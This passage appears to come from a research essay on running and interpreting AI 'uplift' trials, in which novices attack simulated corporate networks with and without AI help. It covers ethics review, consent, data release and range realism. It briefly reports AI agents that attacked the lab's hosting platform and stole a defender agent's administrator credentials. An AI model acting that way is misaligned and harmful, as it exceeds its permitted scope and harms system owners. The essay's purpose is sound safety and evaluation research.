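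An institutional review board (IRB) has to approve the study before it starts. The board checks that the risks are as low as a sound design allows, and that the expected benefits justify the risks that remain. It also checks that the researchers choose participants fairly, obtain informed consent, protect private data and watch for harm during the study.

Informed consent requires that participants receive a clear description of the study, understand it, and decide voluntarily whether to take part. Kenneally and Dittrich recommend a consent form that a 13- or 14-year-old could read. For the insurance firm, the form should explain in ordinary words that software records everything typed on the start box, that attacking anything outside the range may be a crime, and that participants can leave at any time and keep the pay they have earned.

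Under the Common Rule, review boards are not supposed to count the long-range effects of applying a study's findings among its risks, so a board that reads the rule strictly might never consider whether publishing the results of an attack trial would help criminals. The rule doesn't bind an AI company that pays for its own trial, although many universities apply the same standards to all their research.

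Britain has no equivalent statute for non-medical research. University ethics committees review studies under their own policies and public funders' conditions, and they ask much the same questions. Data protection law adds duties in Britain and the EU, because a keystroke log linked to a participant is personal data. Researchers need a lawful basis for processing it and, if the processing is likely to put people at high risk, a written impact assessment beforehand. A participant's agreement to take part doesn't automatically provide that basis, and British universities usually rely instead on research being part of their public task. Applicants for EU research funding also have to consider whether somebody could misuse their results.

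### What the Menlo Report adds

American research ethics is based on the Belmont Report of 1979, which sets out three principles: respect for persons, a favourable balance of benefit over harm, and fairness in who bears the burdens. Kenneally and Dittrich keep all three but apply them to anyone the research could harm, including people who never agreed to take part. In a trial on the insurance firm, those bystanders include the owner of any outside server that an exploit might reach. Before the trial, researchers should list these bystanders and whom to notify if something goes wrong.

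The guidelines allow some risk to bystanders. Someone who studies live malware might accidentally infect other computers, and Kenneally and Dittrich would have a board compare that risk with the risks users face every day. This seems too lenient for an uplift trial. A researcher studying criminals' malware may need to let it contact its controllers, but an uplift trial can run on a range with no route to the internet.

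The guidelines add a fourth principle, respect for law and public interest. It covers checking which laws and contracts apply and being open about methods and results so that outsiders can hold researchers to account. An uplift trial can easily fail on openness, because researchers have good security reasons to withhold the range, the logs and sometimes the results. They can still publish the consent form, the safeguards, the number of incidents and the name of the board that approved the study.

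These guidelines are voluntary, however. When the US government sought comments on them, EPIC (2012), an American privacy organisation, objected that non-binding principles are unenforceable and give individuals few rights. Boards may also lack the technical knowledge to apply them, and Kenneally and Dittrich warn that such boards may wrongly exempt risky studies from full review. Researchers should therefore explain containment in the application, before the board asks about it.

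### What a security conference requires

Conferences can enforce ethical standards by refusing to publish papers that don't meet them. USENIX, an association of computing researchers and engineers, runs one of the main security conferences. Its 2026 conference required every paper to include an ethics appendix of up to one page, normally an analysis of how the work affected each group with a stake in it. The organisers could reject a paper without review if the appendix was missing or inadequate.

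For 2027, USENIX has made the ethics appendix optional but strongly encourages it. Reviewers will still assess ethics and can reject a paper over it. The organisers expect established methods to need little discussion and want authors to concentrate on new or substantial risks. Paying novices to attack a network surely poses such risks, so omitting the appendix would be unwise.

IRB approval doesn't guarantee that a paper will be accepted. In its 2025 guidelines, USENIX notes that boards aren't expected to understand security research well, and that sometimes the most ethical choice is not to do a study or not to publish it. A participant in a range could easily find an unknown flaw in a real product, and under the guidelines, researchers should normally tell its maker immediately. They can leave the sealed range unpatched until the trial ends.

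Other conferences have their own rules. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026) studied the four leading security conferences and interviewed 20 people in the field. They argue that aligning the conferences' rules more closely would make decisions more consistent and researchers less uncertain about what reviewers expect.

### Screening applicants

The most obvious danger to outsiders is that a novice learns to attack networks in the trial and later attacks real ones. Researchers can screen applicants, but screening is less accurate than it sounds. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 applicants would misuse what they learned, and that an interview identifies 7 of them but also wrongly rejects 10% of the others. Of the 106 people rejected, 99 would be harmless.

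The interview would still lower the chance that a trial of 100 people includes at least one who would misuse the training, from 63% to about 29%.

Screening can also remove the people the trial is meant to represent. Suppose a fifth of the population of concern are risk-takers whom the interview would reject. If a model raises their success rate by 30 percentage points and everyone else's by 10, the average uplift is 14 points. A trial that excludes all the risk-takers would measure 10. Random assignment wouldn't correct this, because it makes the arms comparable with each other but not with the people screened out.

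A reasonable compromise is to exclude people only for specific reasons, such as a conviction for computer crime or a stated wish to attack someone, and to report how many were excluded for each reason. Researchers can also measure risk-taking among the people they admit. Beltz and colleagues gave GAMBiT's participants a standard risk-taking questionnaire before the attacks began. If uplift rises with risk-taking within the trial, the trial probably underestimates uplift for the people it excluded.

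Researchers need to justify recruiting novices. Kenneally and Dittrich list technical competency among the attributes that researchers shouldn't use to target people arbitrarily. Studying novices is a good reason to recruit them. Convenience is a weaker reason for a lecturer to recruit their own students, who may also feel unable to refuse.

### Recording, fatigue, pay and reputation

GAMBiT recorded keystrokes and clipboard text continuously, so it would have captured the password of a participant who logged in to personal email on the start box. Chats with the model can be just as revealing, since a participant might ask whether their employer's network has the same weakness. The simplest safeguard is to give participants accounts made for the trial and tell them not to use their own on the study machines. This makes the trial slightly artificial, because participants lose access to their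 saved notes and past conversations with the model. Letting participants pause the recorder also protects their privacy, but researchers should log each pause so that they don't mistake it for inactivity.

Participants who withdraw may also want their data deleted. If three people in an AI arm of 50 leave in frustration without succeeding and their results are deleted, the success rate rises from 40% (20 of 50) to 43% (20 of 47). The consent form can ask for separate permission to keep only the final result if a participant withdraws.

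Eight hours of attacking is tiring, and GAMBiT's participants did it on two days while answering questions every hour. Compulsory breaks protect participants but can favour the AI arm. If an AI agent keeps working through an hour's lunch, that arm gets nine hours of work in an eight-hour trial. Pausing every range at lunch prevents this, but it also hides a real advantage of AI, because an actual attacker can leave an agent running during breaks.

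A large prize for removing the accounts file would encourage participants to try anything, including attacking machines outside the permitted scope. It would also make leaving early expensive. Someone promised $400 for a full day loses all of it by leaving after six hours, whereas at $50 an hour they keep $300. Hourly pay is therefore safer and makes consent more voluntary, but participants paid by the hour may give up sooner than a criminal working for gain. A small bonus for each completed stage, forfeited if a participant deliberately leaves the scope, would restore some motivation.

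A penetration tester who fails where students succeed could be embarrassed, and could lose clients if the result got out, so researchers shouldn't recruit through managers, show a leaderboard or tell employers how anyone did. Promising these protections also helps the trial, because otherwise only very confident professionals may volunteer. Researchers then have to report results in less detail, since a result for "the three testers with over 20 years' experience" would identify them to colleagues.

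Debriefing can repair some of the damage. A professional who failed may be relieved to learn that almost nobody finished the harder attacks, as in RAND's trial. Researchers should also remind participants what the law forbids outside the range and explain any deception. They should wait until the last session to reveal planted traps, because early participants might tell later ones. Researchers don't need to reveal the full solution.

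### The argument for training novices

Researchers who want to run such a trial can argue as follows:

1. The results help people defend networks.
2. Novices can already learn these skills from public courses.
3. No less risky design would answer the question.

If all of this is true, and the safeguards keep the remaining risk small compared with the benefit, training novices is justified.

RAND's trial gives some support to the claim of defensive value. It found that AI helped novices most at the very beginning of an attack, which suggests where a developer's safeguards would matter most. Testing models alone could not have shown this. Aguirre and colleagues also used the trial to recommend that AI developers avoid enabling new would-be attackers, that future studies concentrate on bottleneck tasks, and that regulators require developers to report uplift. A sceptic could reply that much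 of this advice needed no trial, and that the measurements were soon out of date. The claim of defensive value is convincing if researchers can name a decision that depends on the result and will be made while the result is still current, so an ethics board should ask them to name one.

The claim about public courses is true but incomplete. Anyone can download a practice lab and watch somebody solve it, but most people never do. A trial pays them to spend a day on it, and any motivation they gain from working with a model could outlast the trial. Researchers can point out that a day in a range teaches much less than a course, and that a malicious participant no longer needs either, because agents like the one Sperisen and colleagues tested can do most of the work. This reply addresses the concern about skill better than the concern about motivation. Researchers can reduce both concerns by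 using well-known flaws and not handing out worked solutions.

The weakest claim is that no less risky design exists. Testing agents without human participants avoids teaching novices to carry out attacks, but it doesn't show how well a novice would run the agent. A trial with experts can't show what a beginner gains. However, researchers could test whether novices can supervise an agent by giving them a harmless task of similar length, such as repairing a broken network. This test wouldn't capture the model's refusals or the judgement specific to an attack, but researchers would learn a good deal about whether beginners notice when an agent has stalled.

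If agents make attack skills easy to get, a trial with novices adds little danger, but it also adds less information. A board could therefore reasonably require researchers to test agents alone first, then test novices on the harmless task, and recruit novices to attack a range only if an important question remains. Under those conditions, the argument that the trial adds little danger seems sound, though it doesn't justify a trial whose results nobody plans to act on.

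### What GAMBiT and RAND have disclosed

Beltz and colleagues include a short ethics statement in their description of GAMBiT. They state that they collected the data as human-subjects research, with informed procedures "appropriate to the program and context", and that the released notes and survey answers come from consenting participants. Other researchers can get the data through a controlled repository and must follow its terms and any requirements of their own ethics board.

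The ethics statement covers the basic points but gives too little detail to judge how the project treated participants. Beltz and colleagues don't say which board approved the experiments, what participants were paid, or on what terms they could leave. They also don't describe a debriefing, though participants may well have received one. A debriefing matters here because the project planted files and accounts to provoke biased decisions. IARPA, which funds the research, wants such triggers to waste attackers' time and effort, so researchers could hardly have explained them in advance. USENIX's guidelines call for an explanation afterwards in such cases, even when the deception was mild.

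Even less is public about RAND's trial. The published summary by Aguirre and colleagues gives the results and recommendations but doesn't cover ethics review, consent, screening or payment. Those details belong in a trial's full report, and nobody can assess the safeguards for the trial's novices from the summary alone. One paragraph in each summary could state which board approved the trial, how researchers screened participants, what they paid them, and whether anyone withdrew or came to harm.

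### Releasing participant data and attack logs

Logs from a trial with human participants can both expose those participants and help attackers. GAMBiT's three releases total about 5.6 terabytes and include demographics, personality scores, keystrokes and clipboard text. Beltz and colleagues label participants only by number, but this gives limited protection when each experiment has only about 20 people. If the data recorded six age bands, two sexes and four levels of experience, there would be 48 possible combinations. With people spread evenly over them, about two-thirds of 20 participants would have a combination nobody else shared. A colleague who knew somebody had taken part could probably find that person's personality scores.

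Beltz and colleagues also provide cleaned logs, from which they removed repeated keystrokes and sensitive details of how the range is managed. They don't mention checking the logs for passwords or private messages that participants typed, and the release also includes the raw logs, so the controlled repository is an important protection.

RangeFactory's logs came from AI agents, so its developers faced only the danger from attackers. Jiang and colleagues separate their material by role. People who want to test an agent can have the range descriptions and evaluation data, without the hidden goals. Exploits, attack instructions and full logs go through a security review, after which the team may redact or withhold them. They argue that readers can check the paper's overall claims without this material. They don't explain who does the review or what an applicant has to show, so it is hard to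 tell whether an independent critic would get access.

A trial with people could combine this separation with protection for participants.

| Material | Main danger | Reasonable release |
|---|---|---|
| Success by arm and stage | Small groups may identify people | Public, with small groups merged |
| Skill and personality scores | Embarrassment or harm to a career | Approved researchers, with ages and experience in broad bands |
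| Keystrokes, chats and network traffic | Private data, and attacks that others can copy | Approved researchers on a secure computer that doesn't allow downloads |
| Exploits and the scripted solution | Misuse, and contamination of later models | Named reviewers, under a written agreement |

USENIX's rules let authors withhold material if they explain what they are withholding, and the organisers accept misuse by attackers and harm to participants as reasons. They still ask authors to show reviewers as much as they can in confidence, so that someone outside the team checks the evidence.

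Consent limits how researchers may later use the logs. Kenneally and Dittrich hold that consent for one research purpose doesn't carry over to another. Someone who agreed to a study of AI uplift hasn't agreed to let a company train an attack agent on their keystrokes, a realistic prospect now that developers use such logs for training. The consent form should ask about analysis, sharing and training separately. It should also give the deadline for participants to withdraw their data, because researchers can't recall a file that others have downloaded.

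## What a result in a range says about real networks

Suppose the trial on the insurance firm goes well, and 50% of the AI arm remove the accounts file compared with 30% of the control arm. To apply this result to real companies, researchers need an argument with three premises:

1. Access to the model raised people's success in this range.
2. The range resembles real networks in what limits attackers.
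3. The participants resemble the attackers of concern.

If all three are true, the model would raise those attackers' success against real networks, though not necessarily by as much as in the range. To claim that success would rise by 20 points, researchers would also have to show that real attackers fail at each obstacle about as often as the participants did.

### One network and one attempt

A well-run trial can establish that the model helped people on the network tested, but recruiting more people doesn't make up for testing only one network. Suppose uplift averages 15 points across small firms, with a standard deviation of 10 points between firms. A trial on one randomly chosen firm could easily find 5 points or 25, even with thousands of participants. Averaging results from four randomly chosen firms would reduce the standard deviation of the estimate to about 5 points. AISI has the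 same difficulty with AI agents. It treats its range results as weaker evidence than its results on 70 narrower tasks because the ranges offer fewer scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

It is harder to check whether the participants resemble real attackers. A novice in a trial has a day to attack a fixed target for hourly pay, while a criminal can spend weeks on an attack and abandon a company that looks difficult. Criminals may also use different models. O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen attackers combine penetration-testing agents with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to other models. A trial that gives participants the strongest closed model through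 a vetted account may measure help that these attackers can't get.

Criminals can also attack hundreds of networks. Suppose that an attacker gets into 0.5% of companies without the model and 1% with it. A trial would need about 4,700 people per arm to detect that difference. But if the attacker tries 200 companies, and the attempts are independent, the model raises the chance of at least one success from 63% to 87%. If the model also saves enough time to try 400, the chance is 98%. A trial that gives each person one target can't measure the benefit of trying more targets.

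### Why an easier range can raise or lower uplift

Ranges are easier than real networks in several ways, but they don't necessarily exaggerate uplift. Suppose the insurance firm's network has only two hard stages. At the first, finding the credential, 40% of the control arm and 80% of the AI arm succeed. At the second, taking over the payments server, the model doesn't help, and half of those who reach it succeed in either arm. The table shows what happens if the designers remove one stage or the other.

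| Version of the range | Control arm succeeds | AI arm succeeds | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
| Payments server left open | 40% | 80% | 40 points |
| Password printed on the wiki page | 50% | 50% | None |

Both changes make the range easier for both arms. Opening the payments server doubles the uplift, because more of the people the model helped now reach the end. Printing the password removes the uplift, because nobody needs the model's help any more. So when a range lacks an obstacle that a real network has, researchers need to consider whether the model would help people overcome it.

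### The direction of each gap

| Gap between the range and a real network | Effect on measured uplift, in points | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| A solution always exists | Inflates it | How many real networks have no route that either arm could find |
| Flaws are dense | Unknown | How easily people spot each flaw |
| Participants start with initial access | Unknown | How much the model helps people get in |
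| Alerts cost the attacker nothing | Probably inflates it | Which arm sets off more alerts |
| Nobody responds to the attack | Unknown | Which arm recovers better from a response |

If 40% of real companies have no route that anyone in the trial could find in a day, a 20-point uplift in the range would average 12 points across real companies. Participants who know a route exists may also persist longer than a criminal would, though this could help either arm.

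Tests on real products don't guarantee that a solution exists. FrontierCyber, a benchmark from Irregular, gives AI models a goal on phones, databases or live networks that keep their usual defences and contain no planted flaws. Nobody knows the difficulty in advance, as Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026) explains. Irregular has to estimate it from factors such as the number of steps and how many people have already examined the system, then compare the estimate with the results. A trial with people could recruit 100 participants for such a target and find that none of them can solve it.

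Adding more flaws to a range can lower or raise the uplift, depending on how easy the flaws are to notice. Suppose that any one flaw is enough to succeed, and that people notice each flaw 30% of the time unaided and 60% with the model. Going from one flaw to ten cuts the uplift from 30 points to about 3, because almost everyone finds at least one with or without the model. If people instead notice each flaw 5% of the time unaided and 10% with the model, the same change raises the uplift from 5 points to 25.

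A trial that skips initial access can also overstate or understate the model's uplift over the whole attack. According to NCSC figures in ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, 88% of incidents at large organisations began with attackers exploiting public-facing applications, sending phishing messages, misusing valid accounts or exploiting remote services. A trial that starts on the sales laptop measures none of that work. If only 10% of attackers could have reached the laptop, with or without the model, the 20-point uplift shrinks to 2 points over the whole attack. But if the model raises that share from 10% to 60%, the uplift grows to 27 points.

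Alerts probably affect the AI arm more, at least when participants use agents, since the agents that Liu and colleagues tested repeatedly triggered honeypots. Suppose a real security team would stop 40% of the successful attacks in the AI arm and 20% of those in the control arm. Success would fall from 50% to 30% in the AI arm and from 30% to 24% in the control arm, which would reduce the uplift from 20 points to 6. If participants instead learned from the model to attack quietly, so that the team stopped 20% of the AI arm's successes and 40% of the control arm's, the uplift would be 22 points.

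An active defender may change a password or disconnect a host without ending the attack. The attacker then has to find another way in, and a model might be especially useful for that. A passive range would not show this benefit, so adding defenders may not always reduce uplift.

### The limits that AISI puts on its results

When Claude Mythos Preview first completed The Last Ones, AISI concluded that the model could attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had network access. The institute said it couldn't be sure about well-defended systems, because its ranges had no active defenders, defensive tools or penalty for setting off alerts. Help Net Security reports that in May, after a newer version of the model had completed both of AISI's ranges, the institute still listed performance against defended companies as an open question.

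A failure can be just as hard to interpret. In April, Mythos Preview didn't complete Cooling Tower, the industrial range. It got stuck on the range's ordinary IT systems, so AISI warned that the result didn't necessarily show the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

Zero Energy narrowed some of the gaps by running automated endpoint protection, software that watches each host for malicious activity. However, the range had no security operations team, and neither people nor AI responded to the intrusion, according to Help Net Security. The range also lacked the old systems that build up in a real company. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the result didn't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or that it could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift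 in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

AISI also describes the Zero Energy results as a minimum and believes the models' capabilities probably exceed what it has reported (Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). This is compatible with Haigh's caution, because a model can be more capable than its results on one range suggest and still fail against a security team, which the range didn't have.

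### Adding defenders

Sperisen and colleagues conclude from their re-test that capture-the-flag challenges may be approaching saturation, where capable models solve nearly all of them and scores no longer distinguish the models. They think ranges of passive, vulnerable systems may soon follow, so they want tests to include active defenders. AISI likewise expected undefended environments to stop distinguishing the most capable models. Uplift trials can continue past that point, but they will then mostly measure how well people supervise agents.

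Sperisen and colleagues also point out that tests of offence alone leave out AI's benefits for defenders. Suppose a model raises attackers' success rate from 30% to 50%, and new AI tools let companies stop half of the attacks that would have succeeded. Attackers now succeed 25% of the time, less often than before either side had AI. A trial of offence alone would correctly measure how much the model helps attackers, but it wouldn't show whether companies were in more danger.

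*Dynamic cyber ranges* add AI agents that tighten the network's security settings, watch for intrusions and respond during the attack. In tests, these agents cut the attacking agent's success to between 0 and 55%, depending on the scenario, and stopped it completely in several configurations. A smaller model on local hardware defended as well as a frontier model in several scenarios. This is encouraging for trials because researchers could freeze such a model and give every participant the same defender.

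Both sides in these tests were agents, so the results don't show how the defenders would affect uplift. If a defender cut the success rate from 50% to 25% in the AI arm and from 30% to 5% in the control arm, uplift would stay at 20 percentage points. If the control arm's rate fell only to 20%, uplift would fall to 5 points.

Alias Robotics, which promotes the idea, also has a commercial interest in it. Its *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* claims that static environments "severely underestimate real-world risk". The fall in attackers' success suggests the opposite, that a range without defenders makes attackers look more dangerous than they would be against a defended network. More usefully, the company reports that one agent began attacking the platform that hosted the lab after the defenders blocked its routes, and that another read the defender's instructions and stole its administrator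 credentials. A trial with AI defenders would therefore have to keep the defenders' instructions and accounts out of participants' reach.

Researchers could use a commercial security product instead. Prinos and Brush (2026), of the security company Horizon3.ai, set up a GOAD lab with Microsoft Defender XDR as endpoint protection and their company's NodeZero as an automated attacker. They describe leading products of this kind as black boxes that make vendor-specific decisions. Such a product would be hard to standardise, especially if its maker updated it between sessions, and a result with one product might not apply to a firm that uses another.

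### Networks that nobody is watching

A defender of passive ranges can reply that many real networks are almost as passive, and that novices are likely to attack those. A small insurer, for example, may have nobody to read alerts at night. In an open letter to British businesses in April 2026, the business secretary, Liz Kendall, wrote that "attackers go where defences are weakest" (Computer Weekly, *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*). According to the same letter, most successful attacks still exploit simple weaknesses such as outdated software and weak passwords (summarised in Eastern Eye, *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks*).

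The NCSC's recent statements support this view. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, said that far too many organisations have weak technology and operational foundations (Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review*). According to Infosecurity Magazine, Haigh suggested that even Zero Energy may be more secure than many live corporate networks. He also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British enterprise networks on their own.

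Real intrusions show a similar pattern. O Liberal reports that the NCSC has seen a significant increase in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, some of which breached systems or put services out of action. The attackers could attack more quickly and persistently at low cost, but they used no new vulnerabilities.

This evidence makes a weakly defended network a sensible target for a trial with novices, but it doesn't show what proportion of real networks are weakly defended. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks in the year to August 2026, according to ITPro. We can't tell from such reports how often defences stop novices, because many failed attempts go unnoticed or unreported. Nor can we tell how many of the AI-assisted attacks would have succeeded without AI, because there is no control arm.

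The attacks since September also targeted services exposed to the internet, and participants who start inside the network skip that stage. A trial meant to represent these victims should therefore start participants outside the network.

### Staging copies of real systems

Artificial networks give only a limited understanding of the real world, according to DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), a British government post. One way to address this is to attack a *staging copy*, a separate version of a working system on which engineers test changes before they affect real users. AISI did this when it searched its own cloud platform for misconfigurations. The copy contained no real data and was completely independent of the live platform, but it had the same defences and detection systems.

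In that exercise, the attacker started with an ordinary researcher's access to a virtual machine and tried to reach other people's data or steal credentials. AISI used models to review source code, to probe the platform as autonomous agents, and to work with a security researcher who approved each action. Both the agents and the researcher found a previously unknown misconfiguration. Exploiting it took five linked steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed them. One model found the attack for less than £150.

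The exercise also gave realistic evidence about detection. A basic commercial alerting system didn't flag any of the agents' activity. A more advanced system flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to assume credentials. How much noise would have hindered an attacker therefore depended on which monitoring product was running and whether anyone would have acted on its alerts.

The exercise had no control arm, and turning a staging copy into an uplift trial would be difficult. Researchers wouldn't know beforehand how hard the task was for participants, every participant would need a separate copy, and the owner would have to let outsiders study the design of a real system.

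The most serious problem is that flaws in the copy may also exist in the live system, as they did in AISI's case. A participant who solved the copy would then know how to attack the real organisation. Its owner can fix only the flaws that participants report. Staging copies therefore suit trusted professionals much better than recruited novices. Researchers could still improve an artificial range by having professionals attack a staging copy and then planting similar weaknesses in the range's fictional company.

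### Claims that a passive range can support

| Claim | Can a trial on a passive range support it? |
|---|---|
| The model helped people like these on this network | Yes, if the trial was sound and large enough |
| The model helped them reach a particular stage | Yes, if the comparison includes everyone in both arms |
| The model would help similar people on similar, weakly defended networks | Yes, with more confidence if several networks give the same result |
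| Real attackers' success would rise by the same number of points | No, because the gaps can change the uplift in either direction |
| The model would help people evade a security team | No, because the range has no such team |
| The model gives no useful help against real networks | No, even if uplift was near zero, because the range may have left out the stage where it helps |
| More companies will suffer breaches | No, because this also depends on the number of attacks and on defenders' use of AI |

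For the insurance firm, researchers could fairly report that access to the model raised novices' success rate within one working day from 30% to 50%, on a small network without active defenders, starting from an employee's account. Someone running a similar firm with no security staff could reasonably take this as a warning. A bank with a security team on duty all night would need a trial with active defenders.
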